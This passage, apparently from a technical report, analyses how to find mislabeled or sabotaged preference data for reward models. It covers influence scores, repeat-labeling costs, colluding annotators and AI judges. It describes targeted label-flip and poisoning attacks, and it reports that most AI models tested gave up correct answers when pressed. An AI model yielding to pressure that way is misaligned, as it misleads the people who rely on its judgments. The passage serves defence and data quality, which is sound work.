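Each compressed gradient takes 256 KB, so storage for 100,000 comparisons falls to 24.4 GB. Adding up the entries in a bin mixes unrelated ones, but their random signs make the unwanted products cancel on average, so the dot products stay almost the same.

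Compressing that many gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influences then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours and detected errors about equally well. A developer who has stored the gradients can quickly try several validation sets, perhaps one for each suspected bias. After retraining, the gradients are out of date and the 11-hour step must be repeated.

### Finding planted errors

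Min and colleagues tested the scores on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. For length bias, they made the labels of a fifth of the comparisons favor the longer response, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. For sycophancy bias, they reversed 4.17% of labels in favor of the response that two language models had rated as more sycophantic. They then trained Llama-3-8B reward models on the corrupted data. To expose these biases, they used validation sets of 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter response and 171 in which people had preferred the less sycophantic one.

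The table gives each score's AUC for telling reversed labels from untouched ones. It also gives the share of the dataset that annotators would have to review to find 80% of the reversed labels, calculated from the published error rates.

| Score | Length: AUC | Length: share to review | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: share to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 37% | 0.711 | 52% |
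| Model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 65% | 0.585 | 71% |
| Entropy of the model's prediction | 0.589 | 68% | 0.533 | 73% |
| Distance to nearest validation items | 0.582 | 70% | 0.533 | 77% |
| Mahalanobis distance from validation set | 0.576 | 73% | 0.560 | 76% |
| Random order | 0.500 | 80% | 0.500 | 80% |

The two distance scores compare the model's internal activations on a training comparison with those on the validation set. Min and colleagues also asked language models to pick the better response. At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores caught 5.3% more of the length errors than GPT-4o and 25.6% more than Gemini 1.5 Pro. For sycophancy errors, the margins were 14.8% and 11.9%. Both models are now old, and a current one might well do better.

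The length experiment omits a much simpler baseline, which is to flag every label that favors the longer response. All the reversed labels do, so this rule would catch every error. Judging by how often people preferred longer responses in this data, reviewing the flagged labels in random order would find 80% of the errors after checking 50% to 60% of the dataset. That beats every score in the table except influence. The sycophancy experiment is the better test because its errors can't be found by counting words.

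Even with influence scores, finding most of the errors means reviewing many correct labels. In the length experiment, only 14% of the labels reviewed to find 80% of the reversed ones would themselves be reversed, about twice the base rate. The scores are more useful at the top of the list, where Min and colleagues also checked them against real mistakes. They trained on the original labels, took the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores, and had four annotators, including two of the paper's authors, choose the better response without seeing the original label. They did the same with 100 random comparisons.

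| Comparisons reviewed | Mislabeled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 for length bias | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100 from the same data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Top 100 for sycophancy bias | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random 100 from the same data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Min and colleagues also tried using the scores to change how people label. In a simulation on 8,218 HelpSteer2 comparisons, an expert and a novice gave different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The novice's labels agreed with the expert's about 73% of the time. The researchers adjusted the novice's weights to separate the more harmful half of the labels from the rest, which raised agreement by 15.8% and reward-model accuracy by 2.2%. Both labelers were formulas that used identical ratings of each response, so a real novice would be harder to correct. Still, if the labels at the top of the list share a pattern,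 rewriting the instructions may be a better use of money than paying for hundreds of second labels.

### What a corrected label costs

At a hit rate of 47%, a perfect reviewer needs 2.1 labels to find each error, compared with 7.7 for random review at a 13% error rate. Ordinary reviewers make mistakes, and one dissenting label only produces a tie. The last column below assumes a more realistic process in which new annotators are right 80% of the time, the buyer adds a third label after a disagreement, and the majority wins. It subtracts correct labels that the process reverses by accident, and it counts a tie as having nothing to correct.

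| Comparisons reviewed | Error rate | Labels per error found, perfect reviewer | Labels per net correction, 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100, length | 47% | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Random, length data | 13% | 7.7 | 24.0 |
| Top 100, sycophancy | 55% | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Random, sycophancy data | 33% | 3.0 | 7.6 |

Liu and colleagues put the cost of annotating a comparison at $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, a net correction costs $0.53 to $3.70 from the top of the length list and $2.40 to $17 from random review, or 4.5 times as much. In the sycophancy data, where randomly chosen labels were wrong far more often, random review costs only 1.6 times as much.

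The validation set needs a fixed number of labels, regardless of how many flagged comparisons the buyer reviews. Detection stopped improving noticeably after about 50 validation comparisons for length bias and 100 for sycophancy. Labeling 50 comparisons five times each takes 250 labels. If the buyer then reviews only 100 flagged comparisons, the number of labels per net correction rises from 5.3 to 14. Reviewing more comparisons spreads the 250 labels over more corrections, but the hit rate falls further down the list, and the 100 reviewed comparisons were the top 0.7%.

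When responses cost almost nothing to generate, the money for 5.3 labels could instead buy five new comparisons. Min and colleagues measured how well influence detects errors but did not test relabeling under a budget, so their results don't show whether one correction is worth more than five new comparisons.

They retrained the reward model after automatically reversing high-scoring labels. In the sycophancy experiment, reversing the top 6.26% raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on the less sycophantic validation set and lowered it from 74.0% to 68.0% on the opposite set. Over both sets together, accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for a model trained on the data before any errors were planted. They had also used the less sycophantic set to choose which labels to reverse, so the gains would probably be smaller on fresh data. The length results are harder to interpret because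 the reward model was no better than chance before or after the reversals, with accuracy over the whole length validation set rising only from 47% to 49%.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries, then removed the comparisons whose influence scores suggested they most hurt performance on 100 validation comparisons. Accuracy on a separate test set of 1,000 comparisons improved by at most 1.5%, when they removed 10% of the data, and the gain was not statistically significant. To save computation, they had also left out the posts being summarized, so the model's input did not show which summary was more faithful, and many correct labels must have looked arbitrary.

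### Cheaper scores

Training loss takes the least compute of the alternatives, since it requires only one pass over the data. For two responses, ranking by loss is the same as ranking by the model's lack of confidence in the label, which had AUCs of 0.616 and 0.585 in Min and colleagues' experiments. Loss reflects the 1 − g part of influence but not the part that depends on the validation set. A model that has learned a bias from its annotators has low loss on labels with that bias, so ranking by loss puts them near the bottom of the list.

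Both scores approach zero on a wrong label that the model has memorized. Training for fewer passes should help, and for loss, so should cross-validation.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used an ensemble instead. They trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons in different random orders. For each comparison, they averaged the ten gaps between the chosen and rejected scores and called the result preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of the training data, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one comparison with a strength near zero, a user wanted help with a running routine and both responses merely asked what kind, so more votes on it would be wasted.

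As a check on the measure, GPT-4 labeled a held-out set sorted by preference strength. It agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 weakest comparisons, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of the 500 strongest. If GPT-4 were always right, reviewing the weakest 500 would take only 1.2 labels per error found. That is fewer than at the top of the influence list, but the figures aren't comparable because human reviewers judged that list. GPT-4 and the reward models may share preferences that the original annotators did not have.

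Wang and colleagues then split the training data into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. After the labels in the two weakest tenths were reversed, training on either one gave a useful model. In training runs on the full dataset, reversing suspect labels somewhat lowered accuracy on the original validation labels, but gave steadier results on labels from GPT-4 and on those where GPT-4 and the original annotators agreed. Language models trained with the corrected reward models gave less harmful answers according to GPT-4, with a smaller improvement in helpfulness.

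The average gap is the useful part of the ensemble's output. The ten models' scores varied most on both the weakest and the strongest comparisons, so sorting by disagreement would send many obviously correct labels for review. But averaging can't remove a bias that all ten models learned from the same annotators. If most annotators favor long responses, the ensemble will flag the labels of annotators who don't.

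Automatic flags are a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a standard tool for finding label errors, on five preference datasets. It flagged 39% of Anthropic's data and 48% of SHP, a large collection of human preferences, but only 3.6% of HelpSteer. Their reward models judge single responses as good or bad, so a decent response that narrowly lost a comparison may look mislabeled, which could explain some of the gap. Relabeling everything flagged in SHP would mean buying a second label for nearly half of its comparisons.

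### Repairing labels without new votes

Most 2026 work on noisy preferences corrects labels during training instead of buying repeat labels. Pan and colleagues' method drops a fixed share of the data, choosing comparisons whose labels conflict with those of similar items. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reverses labels that are probably wrong, trains ambiguous comparisons towards a tie, and leaves uncertain cases alone. Removing either label reversal or the warm-up period before corrections reduced its performance most. A buyer should similarly train the reward model for a while before using it to choose which comparisons to relabel.

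*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reweights only the labels that the model contradicts. When 10% to 30% of labels were reversed, judges preferred its language model to one trained on the clean labels. According to its theory, in a simple linear model with n comparisons and one label per comparison, no method can reliably identify reversed labels unless the true gap between the responses is at least on the order of log n.

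Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 5% of honest annotators choose the lower-scoring response when the score gap is 3. If 6.56% of labels are reversed, as in the length experiment, and the reward model estimates the gap correctly, a label that contradicts the model has a 59% chance of being reversed. The chance is 16% at a gap of 1 and 91% at a gap of 5. Better scoring can't resolve the doubtful cases, because an honest minority choice and a reversed label look the same. A repeat label can add evidence in these cases, but errors on close comparisons also do the least damage.

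### Validation sets and unstable estimates

What counts as an error depends on the validation set. When Min and colleagues looked for length bias using a validation set in which people had preferred the longer response, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202. The ranking was almost exactly reversed, so a buyer would have paid to recheck the good labels first. A mixed validation set did better than chance but worse than the concise one. With 145 concise comparisons from HelpSteer2, which has different prompts and uses responses from a newer model, the AUC was 0.620.

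A buyer therefore needs some idea of the bias before looking for it. A general validation set is safer when the bias is unknown, and its labels need more care than those in the training set. The final test set should be separate, because validation scores will overestimate the quality of a reward model repaired to fit the validation set.

Researchers disagree about how well influence estimates work in deep networks. Koh and Liang removed images, retrained a small network, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and actual effects. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in deeper ones. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) replied that it remains unclear how fragile the estimates are, because nobody has a robust way to check them in large networks.

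Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reported much worse results for 7-billion-parameter language models. They mixed 20 harmful examples into ordinary training data and tried to trace a model's harmful answers back to them. When half the data was harmful, DataInf ranked a harmful example as most influential 92.5% of the time. When only 8% was harmful, its accuracy fell to 7.3% with one model and 10.0% with another. A simpler method, choosing the training example with the most similar internal representation, was right at least 96% of the time in that setting.

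Similarity did badly in Min and colleagues' experiments, where the distance scores had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.58. The difference is probably due to the tasks. Harmful requests resemble one another, so a search for similar text finds them, but any kind of text can be mislabeled, and the text is the same whether the label is right or wrong. DataInf could still fail to find wrong labels, because they are usually a small minority and it failed in Li and colleagues' experiments when the target examples were rare. The random comparisons in step 4 of the procedure reveal such a failure after a few hundred labels.

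Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found that the approximation can also matter. When they dropped the Hessian and ranked comparisons by gradient similarity alone, the ranking was about as good as random selection at finding harmful comparisons, but better than influence scores at finding helpful ones.

### Errors that hide one another

Influence estimates the effect of changing one label while the others stay fixed. If many labels share an error, changing one has little effect because the others keep the model nearly the same. The model has also learned to predict the error, so 1 − g is small for every label in the group.

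Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, work this out for linear regression with c identical copies of an item. Let h be the item's leverage, which measures how strongly its own label determines the model's prediction for it. Removing all the copies has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. With five copies and h = 0.1, the ratio is 9, so adding up five separate effects would miss almost half of the total. A cluster of damaging labels can therefore rank below a few isolated ones that do less harm. The opposite also happens: two labels can each look harmful while removing both helps less than removing just one. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) likewise found that influence tends to underestimate the effect of removing a group.

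Hu and colleagues show that recalculating the scores after each selection partly solves the problem. For relabeling, a buyer would work in batches and retrain the model between them. Once the first few mislabeled comparisons in a cluster are corrected, the retrained model should assign lower probability to the remaining wrong labels, which should move them up the list. A buyer can also add up the scores for each annotator or type of prompt, which might reveal that one person gave fifty mildly harmful labels, even if none would stand out individually.

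### Minority views at the top of the list

A label can raise the validation loss because the annotator's preferences differ from those of the validation annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a label as one random draw from a population that may be split. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions whether such a split is stable and suggests that labels may also vary with the annotator's state.

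Rechecking only the surprising labels can shrink such minorities. Suppose 88% of people prefer response A in each of 1,000 similar comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. About 120 first labels favor B. If the buyer rechecks only those 120, adds a third label after each disagreement and keeps the majority, about 93 of them change to A. Support for A in the data rises to 97%, and the reward model learns a gap of 3.6, nearly double the original, even though no annotator made a mistake.

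As with early stopping, training on every vote separately avoids this distortion, but it also keeps a careless first label in the data even when later votes outnumber it. Majority labels are better when reviewers can point to a definite mistake, such as a false statement in the chosen response. Asking reviewers for a one-line reason whenever they contradict a flagged label would help separate mistakes from differences in taste.

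## Labels spent per unit of protection against dishonest or correlated annotators

Some annotators give false labels on purpose, either to save effort or to change what the reward model learns. Repeat labels can outvote them, and a buyer can calculate how much protection each extra label provides:

protection per label = (damage under single labeling − damage with repeats) / extra labels

Damage is the number of false labels left in the data, each weighted by how strongly its comparison affects the reward model. If all comparisons matter equally, the inverse of the damage removed per extra label is the number of extra labels needed to remove one false label.

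### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and assigns annotators to them at random. One annotator in ten is dishonest and always gives the wrong answer, while the others are always right. If each comparison is labeled once, about 1,000 labels will be false.

With three labels per comparison, the earlier majority-vote formula gives a 2.8% chance of a false majority. That leaves 280 false labels, so the 20,000 extra labels remove 720 false ones. The tie-break rule, which adds a third label only when the first two differ, gives the same result with 11,800 extra labels.

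| Policy | Extra labels | False labels left | Extra labels per false label removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels each | 20,000 | 280 | 27.8 |
| Two labels, third on disagreement | 11,800 | 280 | 16.4 |
| Five labels each | 40,000 | 86 | 43.7 |
| First to three votes | 23,186 | 86 | 25.4 |

Protection costs more when dishonesty is rarer, because most repeats then go to comparisons that already have the right label. If a share d of annotators is dishonest, the tie-break rule needs

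(1 + 2d(1 − d)) / (d(1 − d)(1 − 2d))

extra labels to remove one false label. This is 39 labels when 3% of annotators are dishonest and 105 when 1% are.

Voting is a weaker defense against dishonest annotators when honest annotators make mistakes. Suppose honest annotators are right only 80% of the time. The dishonest tenth then raises the number of wrong labels from 2,000 to 2,800 under single labeling, and from 1,040 to 1,913 under the tie-break rule. Voting leaves fewer wrong labels with or without the dishonest annotators, but they add slightly more under voting (873) than under single labeling (800), because their false votes combine with honest mistakes to form wrong majorities.

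### Repeats or new comparisons

If new comparisons are free, the developer could use the 11,800 labels on them instead. The dataset would then have 21,800 comparisons and 2,180 false labels, so a tenth of the labels would still be false.

A reward model can tolerate these false labels if they occur at random. At a score gap of 3, for example, reversing a tenth of the labels lowers the share that favor the better response from 95% to 86%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.8. The scores move closer together, but their order stays the same. By the information measure used earlier for the break-even cost ratio, the larger dataset is equivalent to about 14,000 perfect labels and the smaller, cleaner one to about 8,900.

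Labeling new comparisons doesn't help if the false labels all concern one topic. If annotators can choose their own work, the dishonest tenth of them can label every comparison on a topic that makes up a tenth of the data. The reward model then learns the reverse of what people prefer on that topic, and a larger dataset built in the same way has the same problem. If the developer knows which topic to check, 1,900 repeat labels from randomly chosen annotators would correct 810 of the 1,000 false labels, or 2.3 repeat labels per correction.

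### Measured harm from corrupted preference data

Experiments also show that random errors do limited harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a quarter of a reward model's training labels with random ones, and the model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, which was competitive with training on the original labels. With half the labels random, it scored 0.757.

Accuracy can understate the damage, however. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reversed a growing share of labels in Anthropic's preference data. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check would probably miss. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses fell faster, halving at 16% reversed labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion.

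Wu then reversed 30% of the labels, chosen by score gap. Reversing those with the largest gaps left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier argument that errors on close comparisons matter little. A small gap may reflect the model's uncertainty rather than equally good responses, so these labels may improve the model more than the obvious ones do. A buyer worried about sabotage should be slower to stop spending labels on close comparisons than one who expects only honest mistakes.

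*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) directly compared random and deliberate errors. They reversed 30% of the labels on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, which they describe as a severe stress test. They trained simple models by direct preference optimization and measured how far each one was from a model trained on the original labels, so lower numbers are better.

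| Training method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact comparisons | Flips aimed at a chosen outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Corrected for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Highest-impact 30% removed | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |

The same number of false labels did seven times as much damage when they were targeted as when they were random. The correction for random noise worked well on random flips but made targeted ones almost four times as harmful. Penalizing large departures from the starting model kept the distance near 0.10 in every case, but also did so when all the labels were clean. A developer who doesn't know whether errors are random or deliberate can't safely replace label checks with a statistical correction.

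Much smaller shares of corrupted data can do harm. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) corrupted 3% to 5% of the preference data used to train 22 language models. In one set of tests, the frequency of the planted behavior rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the least resistant. Most models otherwise behaved almost normally, and larger models were not reliably safer. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which corrupting 0.3% to 0.5% of the data was enough to do harm.

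In the worked example, when 3% of annotators are dishonest, voting uses 39 extra labels for each false label it removes, so uniform repeats are an inefficient defense against attacks on this scale. Some of the corruption in *PoisonBench* was in the text of the responses. A second annotator may honestly prefer an altered response, so repeat labels would not remove this corruption.

### Repeating the influential comparisons

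Some comparisons affect the reward model more than others. Suppose that a tenth of the comparisons in the worked example account for half the total influence. If reversing every label would cause 100 units of damage, single labeling leaves 10 units of damage, 5 of them in the influential tenth.

| Where the tie-break rule applies | Extra labels | Damage removed | Extra labels per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
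| All 10,000 comparisons | 11,800 | 7.2 | 1,639 |
| The 1,000 most influential | 1,180 | 3.6 | 328 |
| The other 9,000 | 10,620 | 3.6 | 2,950 |

Repeating labels on the influential comparisons prevents five times as much damage per label as repeating them uniformly. If dishonest annotators reverse their answers only on influential comparisons, the advantage grows to 8.6 times, with 1,180 extra targeted labels preventing as much damage as 10,180 extra uniform ones.

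The developer needs a way to find these comparisons that doesn't depend on the suspect labels. Influence estimates come from a model trained on those labels, so an attack can distort the estimates. Yang and colleagues instead score each comparison by how much the two responses differ in the features the model uses. Reversing the label doesn't change this score, so dishonest annotators can't hide a comparison by mislabeling it. They used the score to remove or downweight comparisons, but a developer could also use it to choose which comparisons to label again.

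The score helps find only some of the labels flipped in a deliberate attack. When the flips were aimed at a chosen outcome, the top 30% of comparisons by score contained only 42% of the false labels. If the worked example followed the same pattern, relabeling the top 3,000 comparisons would take 3,636 labels and remove a net 314 false ones. That is 11.6 labels per false label removed, compared with 16.4 for uniform repeats, but 580 false labels would never be rechecked.

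### How dishonest annotators defeat redundancy

An adaptive policy saves money by not relabeling comparisons that appear settled. A comparison with a single plausible but false label appears settled, so the policy leaves the error in place. More repeats won't help if the policy keeps assigning them to other comparisons.

If two dishonest annotators label the same comparison, the tie-break rule fails because their labels match and the developer never buys a third. With random assignment, this happens on 100 of the 10,000 comparisons. If dishonest annotators could arrange to work on the same comparisons, their 2,000 labels would cover 1,000 comparisons twice. The developer would then end up with as many false labels as under single labeling, at double the cost.

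Random answers do more harm when annotators coordinate them. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulated spammers, who each answer at random, and colluders, who all give the same random answer. For example, a majority vote of three honest annotators, each 80% accurate, would be right 89.6% of the time. Adding two spammers would lower this to 82.4%, while adding two colluders instead would lower it to 75.2%.

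Dishonest annotators can also create disagreement to use up the budget. Under a rule that waits for a lead of two, one false label on an otherwise unanimous comparison raises the number of labels needed from two to four. In the worked example, dishonest labels cause all 1,800 tie-breaks. If the developer has budgeted for only 1,000, the other 800 disputes stay unresolved. This sabotage is hard to recognize because, as Pan and colleagues point out, honest annotators also disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. The cap on labels per comparison recommended earlier limits the waste.

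Policies that cancel unnecessary repeats can look safer than they are. *Minority Reports* (2025) predicts whether an annotator will disagree with the eventual majority to decide which assignments to cancel. In simulations on image data, it cut 35% of repeats and still matched the original majority labels with an F1 score of 0.997. But if colluders had won the original vote, this score would count agreement with them as success.

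### The effective number of votes

Votes provide less evidence when annotators tend to make the same errors. If n annotators have equal error rates and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. Their votes are therefore worth

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three votes with correlation r = 0.3 are equivalent to 3 / 1.6 = 1.9 independent votes. Adding more votes at that correlation never raises the total above 1/r, or 3.3.

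The formula also applies to repeat labels from one person, for which Al Forhad and Shi in effect assume r = 0. The annotator in the earlier example, who is wrong 30% of the time and would repeat half of those errors whenever asked, has an r of 0.41, so three answers are worth 1.6 votes. If an annotator never changes an answer, r is 1 and any number of answers is worth one vote.

Effective votes measure the loss of information, but they don't determine how many false labels remain. Suppose that on 30% of the comparisons in the worked example, every annotator copies the first label, while on the rest they answer independently. This gives r = 0.3, and the tie-break rule leaves 496 false labels instead of 280. If the dishonest share instead varies across comparisons, following a beta distribution with the same average and correlation, 729 remain. Removing one false label takes 22 extra labels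 in the first case and 42 in the second.

### AI judges as second annotators

AI judges are cheap enough to check every label, but several judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two sentences relate, using the majority of 100 human answers as the truth. On the main dataset, the nine votes were worth 2.2 independent votes, with a ceiling of about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across the datasets, so people also share errors, but less.

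Correlated errors also reduce the value of extra judges on preference data. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, were worth about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, averaging 92% on 400 RewardBench comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 votes. A second version of one judge, trained from a different random seed, added just 0.11 votes.

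A higher number of effective votes does not always give better labels. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones and got 3.8 effective votes, because the two groups shared few errors. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three strong judges from different companies.

A single AI judge may still be a good check on human annotators, because its errors have no obvious connection to sabotage. Suppose the developer in the worked example asks a judge about every comparison and buys a second human label whenever the judge contradicts the first human label. The table uses judge accuracies of 92% and 71%, the latter being the same three judges' average on 300 comparisons about safety. It assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the false labels.

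| Second opinion | Extra human labels | False labels left | Human labels per false label removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another human | 11,800 | 280 | 16.4 |
| AI judge, 92% accurate | 1,640 | 244 | 2.2 |
| AI judge, 71% accurate | 3,320 | 622 | 8.8 |

At 92% accuracy, the judge cuts the number of human labels by 86% and leaves slightly fewer errors. The saving disappears if annotators secretly copy their answers from a similar model, or if the false labels fall on comparisons that the judge also gets wrong. Unnecessary disputes would also arise where people have preferences that the judge's verdicts don't reflect.

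The judge must not see the label it is checking. Wu asked fifteen AI models to choose between responses, then pressed them to change their answers. Among the thirteen models with a clean test, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

### When more labels make the estimate worse

Buying many cheap labels from a biased source can make an estimate worse. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove this for a different problem, estimating how well a new decision rule would perform from records of an old one. Extra annotations reduce random error but add the source's bias. For some sources, the estimate improves up to a certain number of annotations and then gets worse, while for others even the first annotation makes it worse.

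The same trade-off applies to estimating what share of people prefer response A. Suppose ten unbiased annotators have already voted, and a cheap source favors A 20 percentage points too often. If each vote has a variance of 0.25, the expected squared error after adding n cheap votes is

(0.04n² + 0.25(10 + n)) / (10 + n)²

The error is 0.025 with no cheap votes and falls to 0.021 after about five. From the seventeenth onwards, it is above 0.025, and it eventually approaches 0.04. A buyer who averages human and AI labels should therefore limit how many come from the AI, even if they cost nothing.

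Xiang and colleagues also show that opposite biases in different sources can partly cancel out. To use this, the buyer has to measure each source's bias on trusted examples. Their results concern estimates of average reward, and they did not train reward models.

### Assignment, audits and trusted labels

Random assignment keeps dishonest annotators from choosing their targets or partners. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) also requires that at least two people label every item, that people who share one item also get different ones, and that nobody knows in advance who will share their work. Random assignment meets the last condition and makes complicated forms of collusion harder.

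Random assignment needs a limit on labels per annotator. If the dishonest tenth of annotators in the worked example label three times as fast as everyone else, they supply a quarter of the labels. The tie-break rule then leaves 1,563 false labels instead of 280. The limit should also apply within each topic and to all accounts that appear to belong to the same person.

Audits can cost much less than voting because catching a dishonest annotator allows all of their labels to be removed at once. Suppose 100 annotators, ten of whom always lie, each label 100 comparisons, and a trusted person checks three random labels from each annotator. The 300 checks expose the ten liars, and replacing their work takes 1,000 labels from honest annotators. That is 1.3 labels for each false label removed, or the equivalent of 2.5 ordinary labels if a trusted label costs five times as much as an ordinary one.

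Audits work less well against someone who lies selectively. If a person deliberately mislabels one item in ten and honest annotators never make mistakes, 20 random checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one false label. If honest annotators are wrong 20% of the time, the selective liar is wrong 28% of the time, and telling them apart reliably takes about 300 checks. Auditors should choose at least some labels at random, because a selective liar may avoid comparisons that look suspicious.

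Asking annotators to confirm their own labels is a poor audit. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and explain their choices, but sometimes presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised the response they had just rejected. An auditor should therefore judge the comparison again without seeing the earlier answer.

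Some developers collect labels from their users, who rarely answer the same question twice. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) use different models to generate the two responses a user compares, then track how often each user prefers the stronger model's response. If attentive users do so 70% of the time and careless ones 50%, about 60 labels per user are enough to tell most attentive users from careless ones. This method needs no repeat labels, but it would miss someone who answers dishonestly on only one topic, and it could exclude attentive users who prefer the weaker model's style.

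Weighting annotators by how often they agree with others can reduce accuracy when many are dishonest. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated 40 ordinary workers and five experts, then added up to 40 saboteurs. Once saboteurs made up about 30% of the crowd, weighted voting became less accurate than a simple majority. A Bayesian method kept its accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35%, though its results became erratic.

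*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) proves that a buyer can identify most of the best items in a large collection even if most raters are unreliable, as long as the buyer personally rates some items to provide trusted labels. The number of ratings each person must give depends on the share of reliable raters and the accuracy required, but not on the size of the collection.

Trusted people are also most useful as tie-breakers, where each of their labels settles a disagreement. If they correctly resolve all 1,800 disagreements in the worked example, only the 100 comparisons with two matching false labels remain wrong, compared with 280 under ordinary tie-breakers. If a trusted label costs five times as much as an ordinary one, each additional false label removed costs as much as 40 ordinary labels. Switching from ordinary tie-breaks to the first-to-three rule instead takes 59 labels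 for each additional false label removed.
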